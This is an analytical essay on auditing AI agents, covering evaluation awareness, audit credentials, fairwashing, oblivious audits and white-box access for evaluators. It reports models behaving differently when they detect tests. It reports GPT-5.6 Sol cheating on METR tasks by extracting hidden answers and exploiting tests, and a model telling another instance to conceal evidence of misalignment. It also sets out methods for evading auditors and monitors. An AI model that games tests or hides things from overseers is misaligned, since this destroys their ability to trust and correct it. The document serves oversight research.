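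These scores imply a minimum value for the total variation distance d, which limits how differently an agent can treat two groups of sessions. An AUROC of 0.89 requires d to be at least 1 − √(2 × 0.11), or about 0.53, and a score of 0.76 requires at least 0.31. In the earlier example, where an auditor and an exploiter sent identical queries, d was only 0.01. The benchmark's tests and real sessions also differ in subject and style, so an auditor who copied real sessions closely would leave a model fewer differences to detect.

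Asking a model directly whether it is reading a test probably overstates how often it would notice unprompted, and Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound. The scores are an upper bound only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. It also mattered which models had written the transcripts. In a separate comparison, six models all rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and Li and colleagues found that such differences can change how the tested models rank.

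Other researchers count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and found such reasoning in up to a third of some runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They also cite later work on Apollo's blog, which found that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed purely through training to improve its capabilities. This supports the owner's reply, because that training wasn't meant to teach the model to recognise tests.

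Anthropic also reports, in its 2026 system card for Sonnet 5, that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors. In the card for Mythos 5, it adds that such awareness doesn't always appear in what the model writes. For Mythos 5.2, the company therefore used tools that read the model's internal activity. A second model scored each test transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. According to cheema (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, the Mythos 5.2 card gives little idea of how the choices changed, or whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

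### Recognising a test and acting on it

The owner's reply would be stronger if models that recognise a test reliably acted on that recognition, but the evidence that they do is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study which found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It cites another which found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently.

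OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models on a test of whether they respect warnings with comparable real sessions in Codex, the company's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, Infobae reports, even though they wrote that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of real sessions. What a model thought the test was for seemed to matter. When it guessed correctly, it respected the warning 61% of the time, compared with 23% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the task. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real sessions only roughly, but the result suggests that awareness of being tested can make a model look less safe than it is, as well as safer.

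A small experiment with a newer model found the more familiar pattern, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line that called the task a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. At those rates, Fable 5.2 would have a 48% chance of completing ten labelled runs without cheating, but less than a 2% chance of doing so in ten unlabelled runs. The figures come from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice describes them as very tentative.

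Anthropic has also tried suppressing the awareness directly. The company reports that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour in an earlier model, in a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

Some evaluators already withhold conclusions when a model seems to recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment for this reason.

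The reply is therefore partly right. Models learn to recognise many tests without special training, and owners won't prevent this by choosing not to train them to spot copies. But current recognition is imperfect, and it only sometimes changes what a model does. An owner who trains an agent to detect copies would improve its recognition and also reward it for acting differently when it finds one. In its constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, Anthropic asks the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. An agent that goes silent in copies can't fully follow that instruction.

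An auditor who can't trust tests on copies can still examine real sales, where the agent has no reason to hide its usual behavior. OpenAI does this in addition to running fixed tests, Infobae reports. But this method finds a fault only after it has affected a customer. If the agent lies about rust at random and an auditor checks 1% of its sales, the agent will have told about 100 lies, on average, by the time the auditor catches one.

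## Can an agent be open to verified overseers and closed to everyone else?

If auditors could prove who they are, they could test an agent before it harms any customers, and without helping exploiters. In the simplest version, the auditor presents a credential and the agent enters an audit mode, where it answers fully and consistently, without noise, refusals or checks for copies. The agent stays guarded with anyone who lacks a credential.

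### How the credential would work

The credential could be a digital signature. The overseer keeps a private key, and the agent stores the matching public key. When a session starts, the agent sends a random number, the overseer signs it with the private key, and the agent checks the signature with the public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key.

A credential that identifies auditors breaks the premise that the agent can't tell who is asking. It raises the total variation distance between auditors' and exploiters' sessions from 0.01, in the earlier example, to nearly 1, so the agent can treat the two groups as differently as its owner likes. Switching off that example's 10% noise for auditors could cut the runs they need to catch a lie told once in 1,000 from about 1.5 million to about 3,000.

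The keys work only if the owner controls the computer. A buyer who runs the agent on their own machine can replace the stored public key with their own and sign as the auditor, or edit the software to skip the check. An audit mode therefore suits agents that the owner hosts, or that run on hardware nobody can tamper with. The random number must also be new after every reset, or someone could replay a recording of one genuine audit to unlock audit mode in a copy of the agent.

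Someone also has to decide who counts as an overseer. A signature proves only that the sender has the key, not that they were meant to have it or are using it to test for safety.

The hardest assumption to justify is that the label changes nothing important. Audit mode should switch off the agent's defences and otherwise leave it behaving as it does with customers. But the owner writes both modes, and an owner with something to hide would want the agent to behave well whenever it detects a credential.

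### What a labelled audit certifies

A seller that is honest with credential holders but lies to customers about rust would pass an audit in which the auditors show their credentials. Like the coding assistant that recognised every test, it can tell when it is being tested, because its owner gave it a way to recognise auditors.

Researchers who study fairness audits have worked on this problem in detail, because companies often answer regulators through a separate interface built for audits. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues) proves that an auditor with only this interface cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The threshold, taken from US employment guidelines, requires the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the other group's.

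In the proof, the company knows the auditor's questions and the threshold, so it looks for a set of answers that would pass. If one exists, the company gives those answers, and the auditor learns only that the interface is fair. If none exists, every company would fail on those questions, including fair ones, so the test is useless.

In a simulation, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. It gave women positive predictions at 24% of the rate for men. When the simulated company changed 32% of the women's negative predictions to positive on the audit interface, the auditor concluded that the model complied, even though the model that served ordinary users hadn't changed.

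Smaller violations take far less effort to hide. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, count how many answers a company must change. They measure the disparity d, the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, and the auditor tolerates a disparity of up to ε. One changed answer moves a group's rate by one divided by the size of the group, so changes in the smaller group have the most effect. If that group has n_min members in the audit, the company must change at least

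(|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up. In a balanced audit of 400 queries, each group has 200 members and each changed answer moves a rate by half a percentage point. Two changed answers are therefore enough to hide a disparity that exceeds the tolerance by 0.01. If one group had only 40 members, a single answer would do.

Choosing questions more cleverly may not help. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study a company that switches models after the audit without changing any audited answer, as in Yan and Zhang's example. They prove that if the company's models can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling. The disparity can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and an auditor who has seen the decisions for 10% of each group can narrow that range only from a width of 2 to 1.8.

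Such flexibility usually reduced accuracy very little in their experiments, which tested four kinds of model on three datasets. Choosing the settings that were hardest to audit lowered accuracy by less than 1% in ten of the twelve combinations. Models tuned only for accuracy were mostly easy to audit, so a company would usually have to make its model hard to audit on purpose. These were small models for tables of data, but an agent built on a large language model can fit far more complicated patterns. If it also receives a credential, it doesn't have to memorise which questions the auditor asked.

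### Inspectors who pose as customers

A credential makes it easy for an auditor to observe the agent in audit mode, but the agent's ordinary conduct matters more. To check whether the two match, the auditor has to see how the agent treats people without a credential. The direct way is to pose as a customer, but the auditor then faces every defence the owner built against unlabelled probes and is no better off than an exploiter.

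An owner may also recognise inspectors who don't announce themselves. The ride-hailing company Uber did this with a tool called Greyball, which the New York Times revealed in March 2017. *Uber Has Reportedly Evaded Authorities With a Secret Program* (Vanian, 2017) describes the tool as part of a programme for identifying people whom Uber suspected of violating its terms of service. The tool helped drivers in some countries avoid threats from competitors, and Uber then learned that it also worked against the authorities. Once Uber had tagged an account, the app could show its user fake cars or no cars at all. Uber said that the programme turned away people who meant to harm drivers, competitors trying to disrupt its business, and opponents who colluded with officials on "stings".

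Uber used ordinary clues to identify officials. According to Fortune (2017), its Greyball tool could ignore or cancel ride requests made near enforcement agencies, or from accounts whose credit cards seemed to belong to government workers. In Portland, Oregon, the tool tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which the city identified as government officials'. The Register's *Portland posts full report on Uber's dirty dealings with Greyball* (2017) quotes official findings that Uber used the tool there from 5 to 19 December 2014, while operating illegally, and denied 29 ride requests from the city's enforcement officers.

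An inspector can mistake a cancelled ride for bad luck. The press revealed Uber's Greyball tool more than two years later, and Portland obtained the details with a subpoena. Engadget's *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities* (2017) reports that the city imposed no penalty and found no evidence that Uber was still evading officials there.

The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) says that the bureau's 2015 pilot scheme prohibited companies from blocking city officials, and that permanent rules in force since January 2016 require companies to submit to audits on request. Minh Dan Vuong, a senior city auditor, nevertheless warned that the bureau could not yet rule out evasion by a company, even where its drivers cooperated with inspectors. The city's auditors recommended surprise inspections and better checks on companies' self-reported data.

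With little extra work, the owner of a bargaining agent could do what Uber did, because an auditor's unlabelled questions look much like those of a buyer probing for the agent's price limit.

### Comparing audit mode with a second source

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that auditors compare the audit interface with a source of answers that the company doesn't control. They mention that researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. The official interface alone would have given auditors no reason for suspicion.

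If the two sources should match exactly, one mismatch proves manipulation. Usually they don't. For example, the audit interface of a hiring tool may list each applicant's gender, while the public one shows only a CV, so the auditor has to guess gender from the first name. Let q be the probability that an honest company's answers appear not to match because of such errors. If the company has changed a share γ of the answers, the probability of a mismatch rises to

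γ(1 − q) + (1 − γ)q.

The auditor accuses the company when there are more mismatches than honest errors would plausibly produce. In the income simulation, guesses based on names were right 94.2% of the time, so 127 comparisons with an honest company would produce about seven mismatches. If the company had changed one in ten of the compared answers, the auditor should expect about 19. In the simulation, the auditor caught the company 70% of the time with 127 comparisons out of a budget of 750 queries, and almost every time with about 340. But using more queries for comparison leaves fewer for estimating the disparity.

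The auditor must not take the error rate, q, from the company. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company which supplies q can set it high enough to cover its manipulation, and then no number of comparisons will reveal the manipulation. An agent's owner can hide the agent's rare lies in the same way, by overstating the noise in its answers.

The method also assumes that the company doesn't recognise the auditor on the public interface. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that auditors change their network addresses and imitate ordinary users. The inspectors investigating Uber would also have needed different credit cards.

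For a selling agent, the safest second source is probably its real customers, because it can't stay in business without dealing with them. Customers could give the auditor their conversations with the agent, and the auditor could replay their messages in audit mode and compare the replies. About 300 conversations would give a 95% chance of exposing an agent that departs from its audit mode in 1% of sales, if replies in the two modes otherwise match. If the agent randomises, its replies will sometimes differ by chance, so the auditor would have to compare how often each kind of reply occurs in each mode.

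Owners and customers could both cheat. An owner who logs every sale could have the agent repeat its logged replies when the auditor replays a conversation, and behave perfectly when the auditor starts a new one. A competitor could submit forged conversations, unless the agent signs its messages. Some faults also won't show up in customers' records. If the agent fixes prices with a rival seller's agent, neither side has a reason to hand over the conversation.

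### Knowing the right answers in advance

An auditor might instead detect manipulation by checking whether a company's answers are plausible. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, give the auditor questions with known correct answers, such as photographs labelled by whether the person is smiling. An honest company's model should get most of these right. Changing answers to look fair will introduce more errors, and the auditor can detect the manipulation if there are too many.

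The auditor has to keep the correct answers private. If the company knows what the auditor considers plausible, it can pick answers that are both fair and plausible, and the method fails.

To calculate the chance of detection, the paper treats each possible set of answers to n questions as a point in n-dimensional space. The auditor accepts any point within a distance τ of the correct answers. The company starts from its true answers, which are equally likely to be anywhere in that region, and moves to the nearest fair set of answers. The auditor catches it if this takes it out of the region. Let δ be the distance from the correct answers to the nearest fair set, and let x = δ/τ. The probability of detection is then

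1 − (1/W) × [∫₀^arccos(x) sinⁿθ dθ + x(1 − x²)^((n−1)/2)],

where W is the integral of sinⁿθ from 0 to π/2. (The published formula has a minus sign in place of the plus, which can give probabilities above 1.) With x = 0.1, the auditor catches the company about 20% of the time with 100 questions and 98% of the time with 1,000.

The experiments were less encouraging, because companies could typically hide a disparity of 10 to 20 percentage points, often all of the disparity in their models. The researchers raised the number of questions to as many as 5,000 in four settings. In one, recognising smiles, the disparity a company could hide shrank to zero. In the other three, companies could always hide some, because even honest companies' models make enough errors on those tasks for deceptive answers to pass as ordinary mistakes.

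Prior knowledge is even less useful against a seller that lies to customers about rust. In the photograph example, fair answers look suspicious because they are less accurate. But when an auditor asks the seller about a rusty bicycle, the true answer also passes the audit. The agent gives that answer in audit mode, so the auditor's knowledge of the bicycle reveals no lie. This is the x = 0 case in the formula, where the probability of detection is zero.

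### Secret checks and oblivious audits

A company can also adapt to an audit by watching what the auditor looks for. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues describe a case, reported by Reuters in 2025, in which Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public advertisement library for scams. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators therefore saw a cleaner library without Meta having to check all its advertisements.

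One countermeasure is to include secret check queries, whose true answers the auditor already knows from elsewhere. Suppose the company changes m of the n answers in an audit that contains k checks, and fails to recognise each check with probability q (here q no longer stands for an error rate). The probability that it changes at least one check it hasn't recognised, and so gets caught, is

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

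If the company needs to change only two of 400 answers, checks will rarely catch it. With q = 0.8, five checks would catch it 2% of the time, and 50 checks would catch it 18% of the time.

In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed an oblivious audit, in which the company doesn't know which of its answers the auditor reads. It has three steps:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate questions.
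2. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which prevents it from changing them later.
3. The auditor reads a random selection through private information retrieval, a way to fetch an entry from a database without revealing which one.

In the third step, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position of the entry it wants and 0 everywhere else. The company multiplies its database by this list without being able to read it, and the auditor decrypts the result. In the paper's tests, this took about 0.1 seconds for a one-gigabyte database and 3.6 seconds for an eight-gigabyte one. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which matters to a company with trade secrets.

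The company now has to look fair on a selection it can't predict. To pass with probability 1 − β, it is enough for it to change

(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/β)/n_min)) × N_min

answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group among the candidates. Take a balanced set of 2,000 candidates, an audit of 400 and a disparity 0.01 above the tolerance. By this formula, the company can be 95% sure of passing if it changes 220 answers, or 11% of the candidates, compared with 0.5% in the ordinary audit. Five secret checks would then catch it 37% of the time instead of 2%.

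That comparison makes the protocol look better than it is, because the company needs fewer than 220 changes. If it accepted a 50% chance of failing, about ten changes would be enough, which is again 0.5% of the answers. In the paper's tests on credit, criminal-justice and hate-speech data, the oblivious audit often roughly doubled the probability of detection. With 50 checks, that probability rose from 68% to 90% in the best case and from 1.5% to 2.8% in the worst. But the simulated company removed half of its disparity in the ordinary audit and essentially all of it in the oblivious one, and that difference alone doubles the share of changed answers.

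An oblivious audit hides which questions the auditor reads, which would stop a company from correcting only the cases about to be inspected, as Meta reportedly did. But it doesn't hide the audit itself, so an agent in audit mode could behave well in all 2,000 candidate situations. To catch this, the auditor would need to secretly check how the live agent behaves in some of those situations, which again requires dealing with the agent without being identified as an auditor.

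### Lost and borrowed credentials

A buyer who obtains a credential no longer needs ten questions to find the $700 limit, because an agent in full audit mode will state it when asked. The buyer could also test false deadlines and flattery on the agent without resistance. The owner might not notice, since the session would look like an audit.

The risk grows with the number of overseers. If 20 organisations hold credentials and each has a 2% chance of losing one in a year, the chance of at least one loss is about 33%. The owner can cancel a lost credential, but a copy of the agent that someone made earlier and runs offline will still accept it. Impostors are also a danger, as Anthropic found with its accounts for security research.

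The owner can limit the damage by keeping real secrets out of audit mode. If the audited copy has an invented limit of $430, it never has to contain the real $700. This doesn't protect facts that auditors and exploiters both want, such as whether the agent falls for false deadlines. The owner could also approve each audit, which makes a stolen credential harder to use but gives the owner advance notice of every audit.

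### Overseers with interests of their own

A genuine overseer may also misuse its access. A consultancy could test the seller's agent one week and advise a large buyer the next. The developer of the underlying model is an overseer too, and it may supply both the buyer's and the seller's agents. Either overseer could profit from knowing the $700 figure.

An overseer may instead favour the owner. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) studies auditors who pool their results because no single auditor has enough representative questions. They share only totals, such as how many comments about Christians and how many about Muslims a model classified as toxic. In one simulation, 20 honest auditors tested a model with a true disparity of −0.23. Two others who invented their totals were enough to make the model pass as fair, and a third pushed the estimate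 past zero.

Biswas and colleagues' defence divides the audit into rounds and gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. An honest auditor draws from the same set of questions every time, while a dishonest one must keep adjusting its totals to cancel out the others'. The defence cut the average error by up to 78%, and no moderately or very unfair model passed even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Nearly fair models were harder to protect, because a small shift in the estimate changes the verdict. The method also assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate, and that the company can't distinguish audit queries from ordinary ones, which an audit mode would let it do by design.

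### Could learned concealment spread to overseers?

An agent trained to hide things from counterparties might also hide things from overseers, even verified ones. No experiment seems to have tested this directly by training a model to conceal its limits from unverified counterparties and then measuring how candid it is with verified overseers. The existing evidence comes from other kinds of narrow training.

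Some evidence suggests that the worry is reasonable. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained buyers only for profit, the buyers also became less honest, though they misled counterparties, not overseers. OpenAI's finding about supervised reasoning is more relevant, because a model learned to hide its intentions from the overseer's own monitor. But that training penalised the model for what the monitor detected, whereas an owner who wants an audit mode would reward the model for being open with overseers.

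In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as malicious advice, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a security class. This suggests that an agent trained to conceal information from counterparties is less likely to conceal it elsewhere if the training presents concealment as an ordinary part of bargaining, which both sides expect, rather than as deceit.

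In another version of the experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request, and its broader misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger. A credential might similarly keep whatever the agent learns about concealment out of its sessions with overseers. But if training to conceal made the agent dishonest in other ways, that dishonesty might also appear only in sessions without a credential, and a labelled audit would miss it.

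A direct test would take fairly little work. Researchers could train one copy of a model to hide its price limit from anyone without a credential, and give a second copy the same bargaining practice without the secrecy. They would then lead both copies into minor misconduct, such as overcharging a customer, and question them about it while presenting a valid credential. About 200 questions to each copy would usually be enough to detect a fall in truthful answers from 90% to 80%. Asking the same questions without the credential would show whether the secrecy had spread beyond prices.

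## Does access to the model's internals and reasoning avoid the problem?

A credential helps an auditor only if the agent recognises it, and an agent that recognises auditors can behave well only for them. An auditor who can look inside the agent doesn't need to be recognised. This access makes the last of the four premises behind the conflict false, that neither side has any information except the agent's answers.

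Access takes six main forms: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its internal activity while it works, its raw reasoning, versions without safeguards, information about its training, and logs of real use. None of these bypasses all three of the owner's defences.

| What the auditor gets | Randomising | Withholding | Copy detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Largely | Largely | No |
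| Internal activity | No | Partly | Partly |
| Raw reasoning | Partly | Yes, where the provider hides it | Only if the agent writes down its suspicion |
| Version without safeguards | No | Yes | No |
| Training information | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Logs of real use | No | No | Yes |

Access to the model's weights helps most when the agent randomises its answers. Before a language model produces each word, it computes a probability for every possible next word. If the agent answers offers with a single word, the auditor can read off the probability of "accept". If an agent sells below its limit once in 1,000 runs, the auditor would see a probability of 0.001 in a single run, whereas an auditor who saw only the answers would need about 3,000 runs to be fairly sure of seeing such a sale. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) mention these probabilities in *Expanding External Access to Frontier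 AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* as a way to make results less variable. But many agents reason before they answer, and the probability then depends on the reasoning written in that run, so the auditor still needs a sample of runs. If separate software randomises the answers, the auditor needs access to that software too.

An auditor with the weights can also retrain the agent to stop refusing, and some developers supply a version without safeguards that doesn't refuse. Either way, the auditor is studying a slightly different model, which may be more or less willing to lie than the deployed one. Neither method prevents the agent from detecting that it is a copy, because the auditor is still running it offline.

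Providers hide a model's raw reasoning mostly to stop rivals from copying the model, so giving testers access means reversing that decision. If software flips some of the agent's answers afterwards, the reasoning also helps testers by showing which answers the agent meant to give. The model's internal activity can reveal a suspicion that the agent doesn't write down, and sometimes a fact that it won't state.

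Training information is mostly useful for finding out which defences exist. If the owner rewarded the agent for going silent in copies, the training data will show it. The auditor can also combine training information with the deployment settings to find the true noise rate, which the owner might otherwise overstate to cover rare lies. Logs come from real sales, so copy detection doesn't affect them. But they record only what the agent did, including its refusals.

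This access gives testers an advantage only while counterparties lack it. If the seller runs on an open-weight model, a buyer can also read its weights and internal activity, though not the owner's instructions or sales records.

### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three aspects: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to test it. With black-box access, an evaluator can query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as word probabilities or some internal activity. White-box access gives the evaluator full access and lets them retrain the model. From these, Charnock and colleagues build three access levels.

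| Level | Model access | Information | Term in the EU Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | Releases with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | Step-changes in capabilities, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

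The Code is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the Code doesn't specify what that means in practice. The match between the levels and the Code's terms is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation.

The Code is more specific about developers' own evaluators. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), their access should include the model's reasoning and, as appropriate, its internal activity and word probabilities. The Code also asks developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming, and to leave a safety margin for what tests may miss.

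*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors access to more of the company. This would include secure access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the audit's scope. Staff interviews could matter a good deal for the $700 seller, since an engineer might tell the auditor that the company trained the agent to spot fake deposits.

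Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. AAL-1 is the best current practice. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, relies less on what the company says. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out material deception by the company. An auditor could therefore have white-box access to a model and still be unable to rule out that the company chose misleading things to show.

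Most evaluators get much less than this, often only black-box access and days instead of weeks. Charnock and colleagues report, for example, that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What METR learned about GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, whose experiment measured how much monitors miss without a model's reasoning, used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this review detected many cases of cheating and helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. A checklist can cover facts that no test reveals, but the evaluator largely has to trust the developer's answers.

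In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning, updated answers to a questionnaire, and information about incidents inside the company. METR's access to the model itself was still black-box by Charnock and colleagues' definitions, because METR worked through an interface that didn't show the model's internal activity.

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The time horizon estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the attempts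 that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate what the model could have done honestly, and counting it as a success rewards a different skill. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR's access therefore let it find a problem with the measurement but not correct it. METR relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software and research skills weren't far beyond those of its rivals.

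The incidents were at least as informative as the tests. In some, the model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared such conduct, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR also gave OpenAI credit for monitoring internal use extensively and for not training the model against its own reasoning.

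This reassurance is limited, because OpenAI can't tell from the cases it caught how many it missed. METR says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, because the models may have learned to evade detection. An evaluator who sees only a finished model can't tell whether it behaves better or has become better at hiding its faults, and METR concludes that checking this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

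### Suspicions that a model doesn't write down

Apollo Research's case for white-box access is based on the same difficulty. In May 2026 it argued that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects any black-box result. Apollo would benefit from wider access, but it cites some direct evidence.

In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which o3 reasoned about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. In the first comparison, an auditor who relied on the unedited runs would have seen little more than half the covert actions. Users with ordinary black-box access can't make such edits.

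Editing the reasoning helps only when the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, it found unwritten evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. Apollo Research reports that a later Anthropic tool, which turns internal activity into written explanations, produced signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, even though the model never mentioned being tested.

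Anthropic suppressed awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by inhibiting the related internal patterns. This method would be the most direct answer to the $700 seller's copy detection. The auditor would suppress whatever pattern appears when the agent notices a fake deposit, then question the agent as though the sale were real. But suppressing one pattern may disturb others, so a lie told afterwards might not reflect how the agent usually behaves. To check for this, the auditor could suppress an unrelated pattern equally strongly and see whether the agent still lies.

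Based on these experiments, Apollo recommends giving evaluators access to the model's raw reasoning and internal activity, the ability to retrain it, versions with fewer safeguards, and any tool the developer itself uses to suppress evaluation awareness. Apollo also recommends that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever the developer's own staff used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

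The detection rates show that there is something to look for, but not how accurate the tools are. Suppose a tool flags a share t of the transcripts in which the model is aware of the test, and a share s of the others. If it flags a share f overall, the true share of aware transcripts is

(f − s)/(t − s).

Suppose the tool flags 6.5% of transcripts (f) and catches 60% of those in which the model was aware (t). The model was then aware in about 9% of transcripts if the tool wrongly flags 1% of the others (s), but in under 3% if it wrongly flags 5%. The same uncertainty applies to the 43% of transcripts in which Anthropic found that awareness had shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2. To measure t and s, researchers need models whose awareness they already know, such as models they trained to react to a particular sign. Even then, a tool that finds trained awareness may miss awareness that arises without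 training.

### Could internal evidence become uninformative too?

Apollo argues that a signal in a model's internal activity is harder to suppress through training than one in its outputs. That seems plausible, but suppression is still possible. OpenAI found that strong supervision of a model's reasoning taught the model to hide its intentions, and a developer who rewarded a model for not triggering an internal detector could get a similar result.

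A developer can also do this by accident. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the versions of an agent that conceal something, and the developer retrains the agent whenever the detector raises an alarm. If every new version still conceals something, and the detector's chances of catching each one are independent, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of the first ten versions will pass. The developer would deploy that version because the detector raised no alarm. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes to examine whether a developer's training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. This requires the final model and a record of the earlier versions and what the developer did about them.

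Noise, refusals and copy detection help the owner commercially because counterparties see the agent's answers. If counterparties can't see the agent's internal activity, disguising that activity gives the owner no advantage over them. Hiding a price limit should therefore damage internal evidence much less than it damages test answers. The exceptions are agents that run on open-weight models and owners who have something to hide from overseers. A strategic model could also be an exception if it has its own reasons to conceal what it is doing.

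The model is also only part of the agent. The owner of the $700 seller could keep the limit in a separate program that approves or blocks each sale, and the model's internal activity would then contain no information about it. Brundage and colleagues warn against assessing a whole system by one component alone. An auditor would need to inspect the program too, though for a simple rule that could be easier than interpreting a neural network.

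Finally, auditors may get more evidence than they can read. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

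### Access on the developer's terms

Even good tools help an auditor only if the developer lets the auditor use them and report the results. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

METR, for example, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. Both sides understood informally that the review was about confidentiality, and METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

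Similar limits affected a larger exercise in early 2026, in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A developer would be unlikely to volunteer such an alarming conclusion. But METR also tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls for clearer standards on what developers should disclose to assessors and the public.

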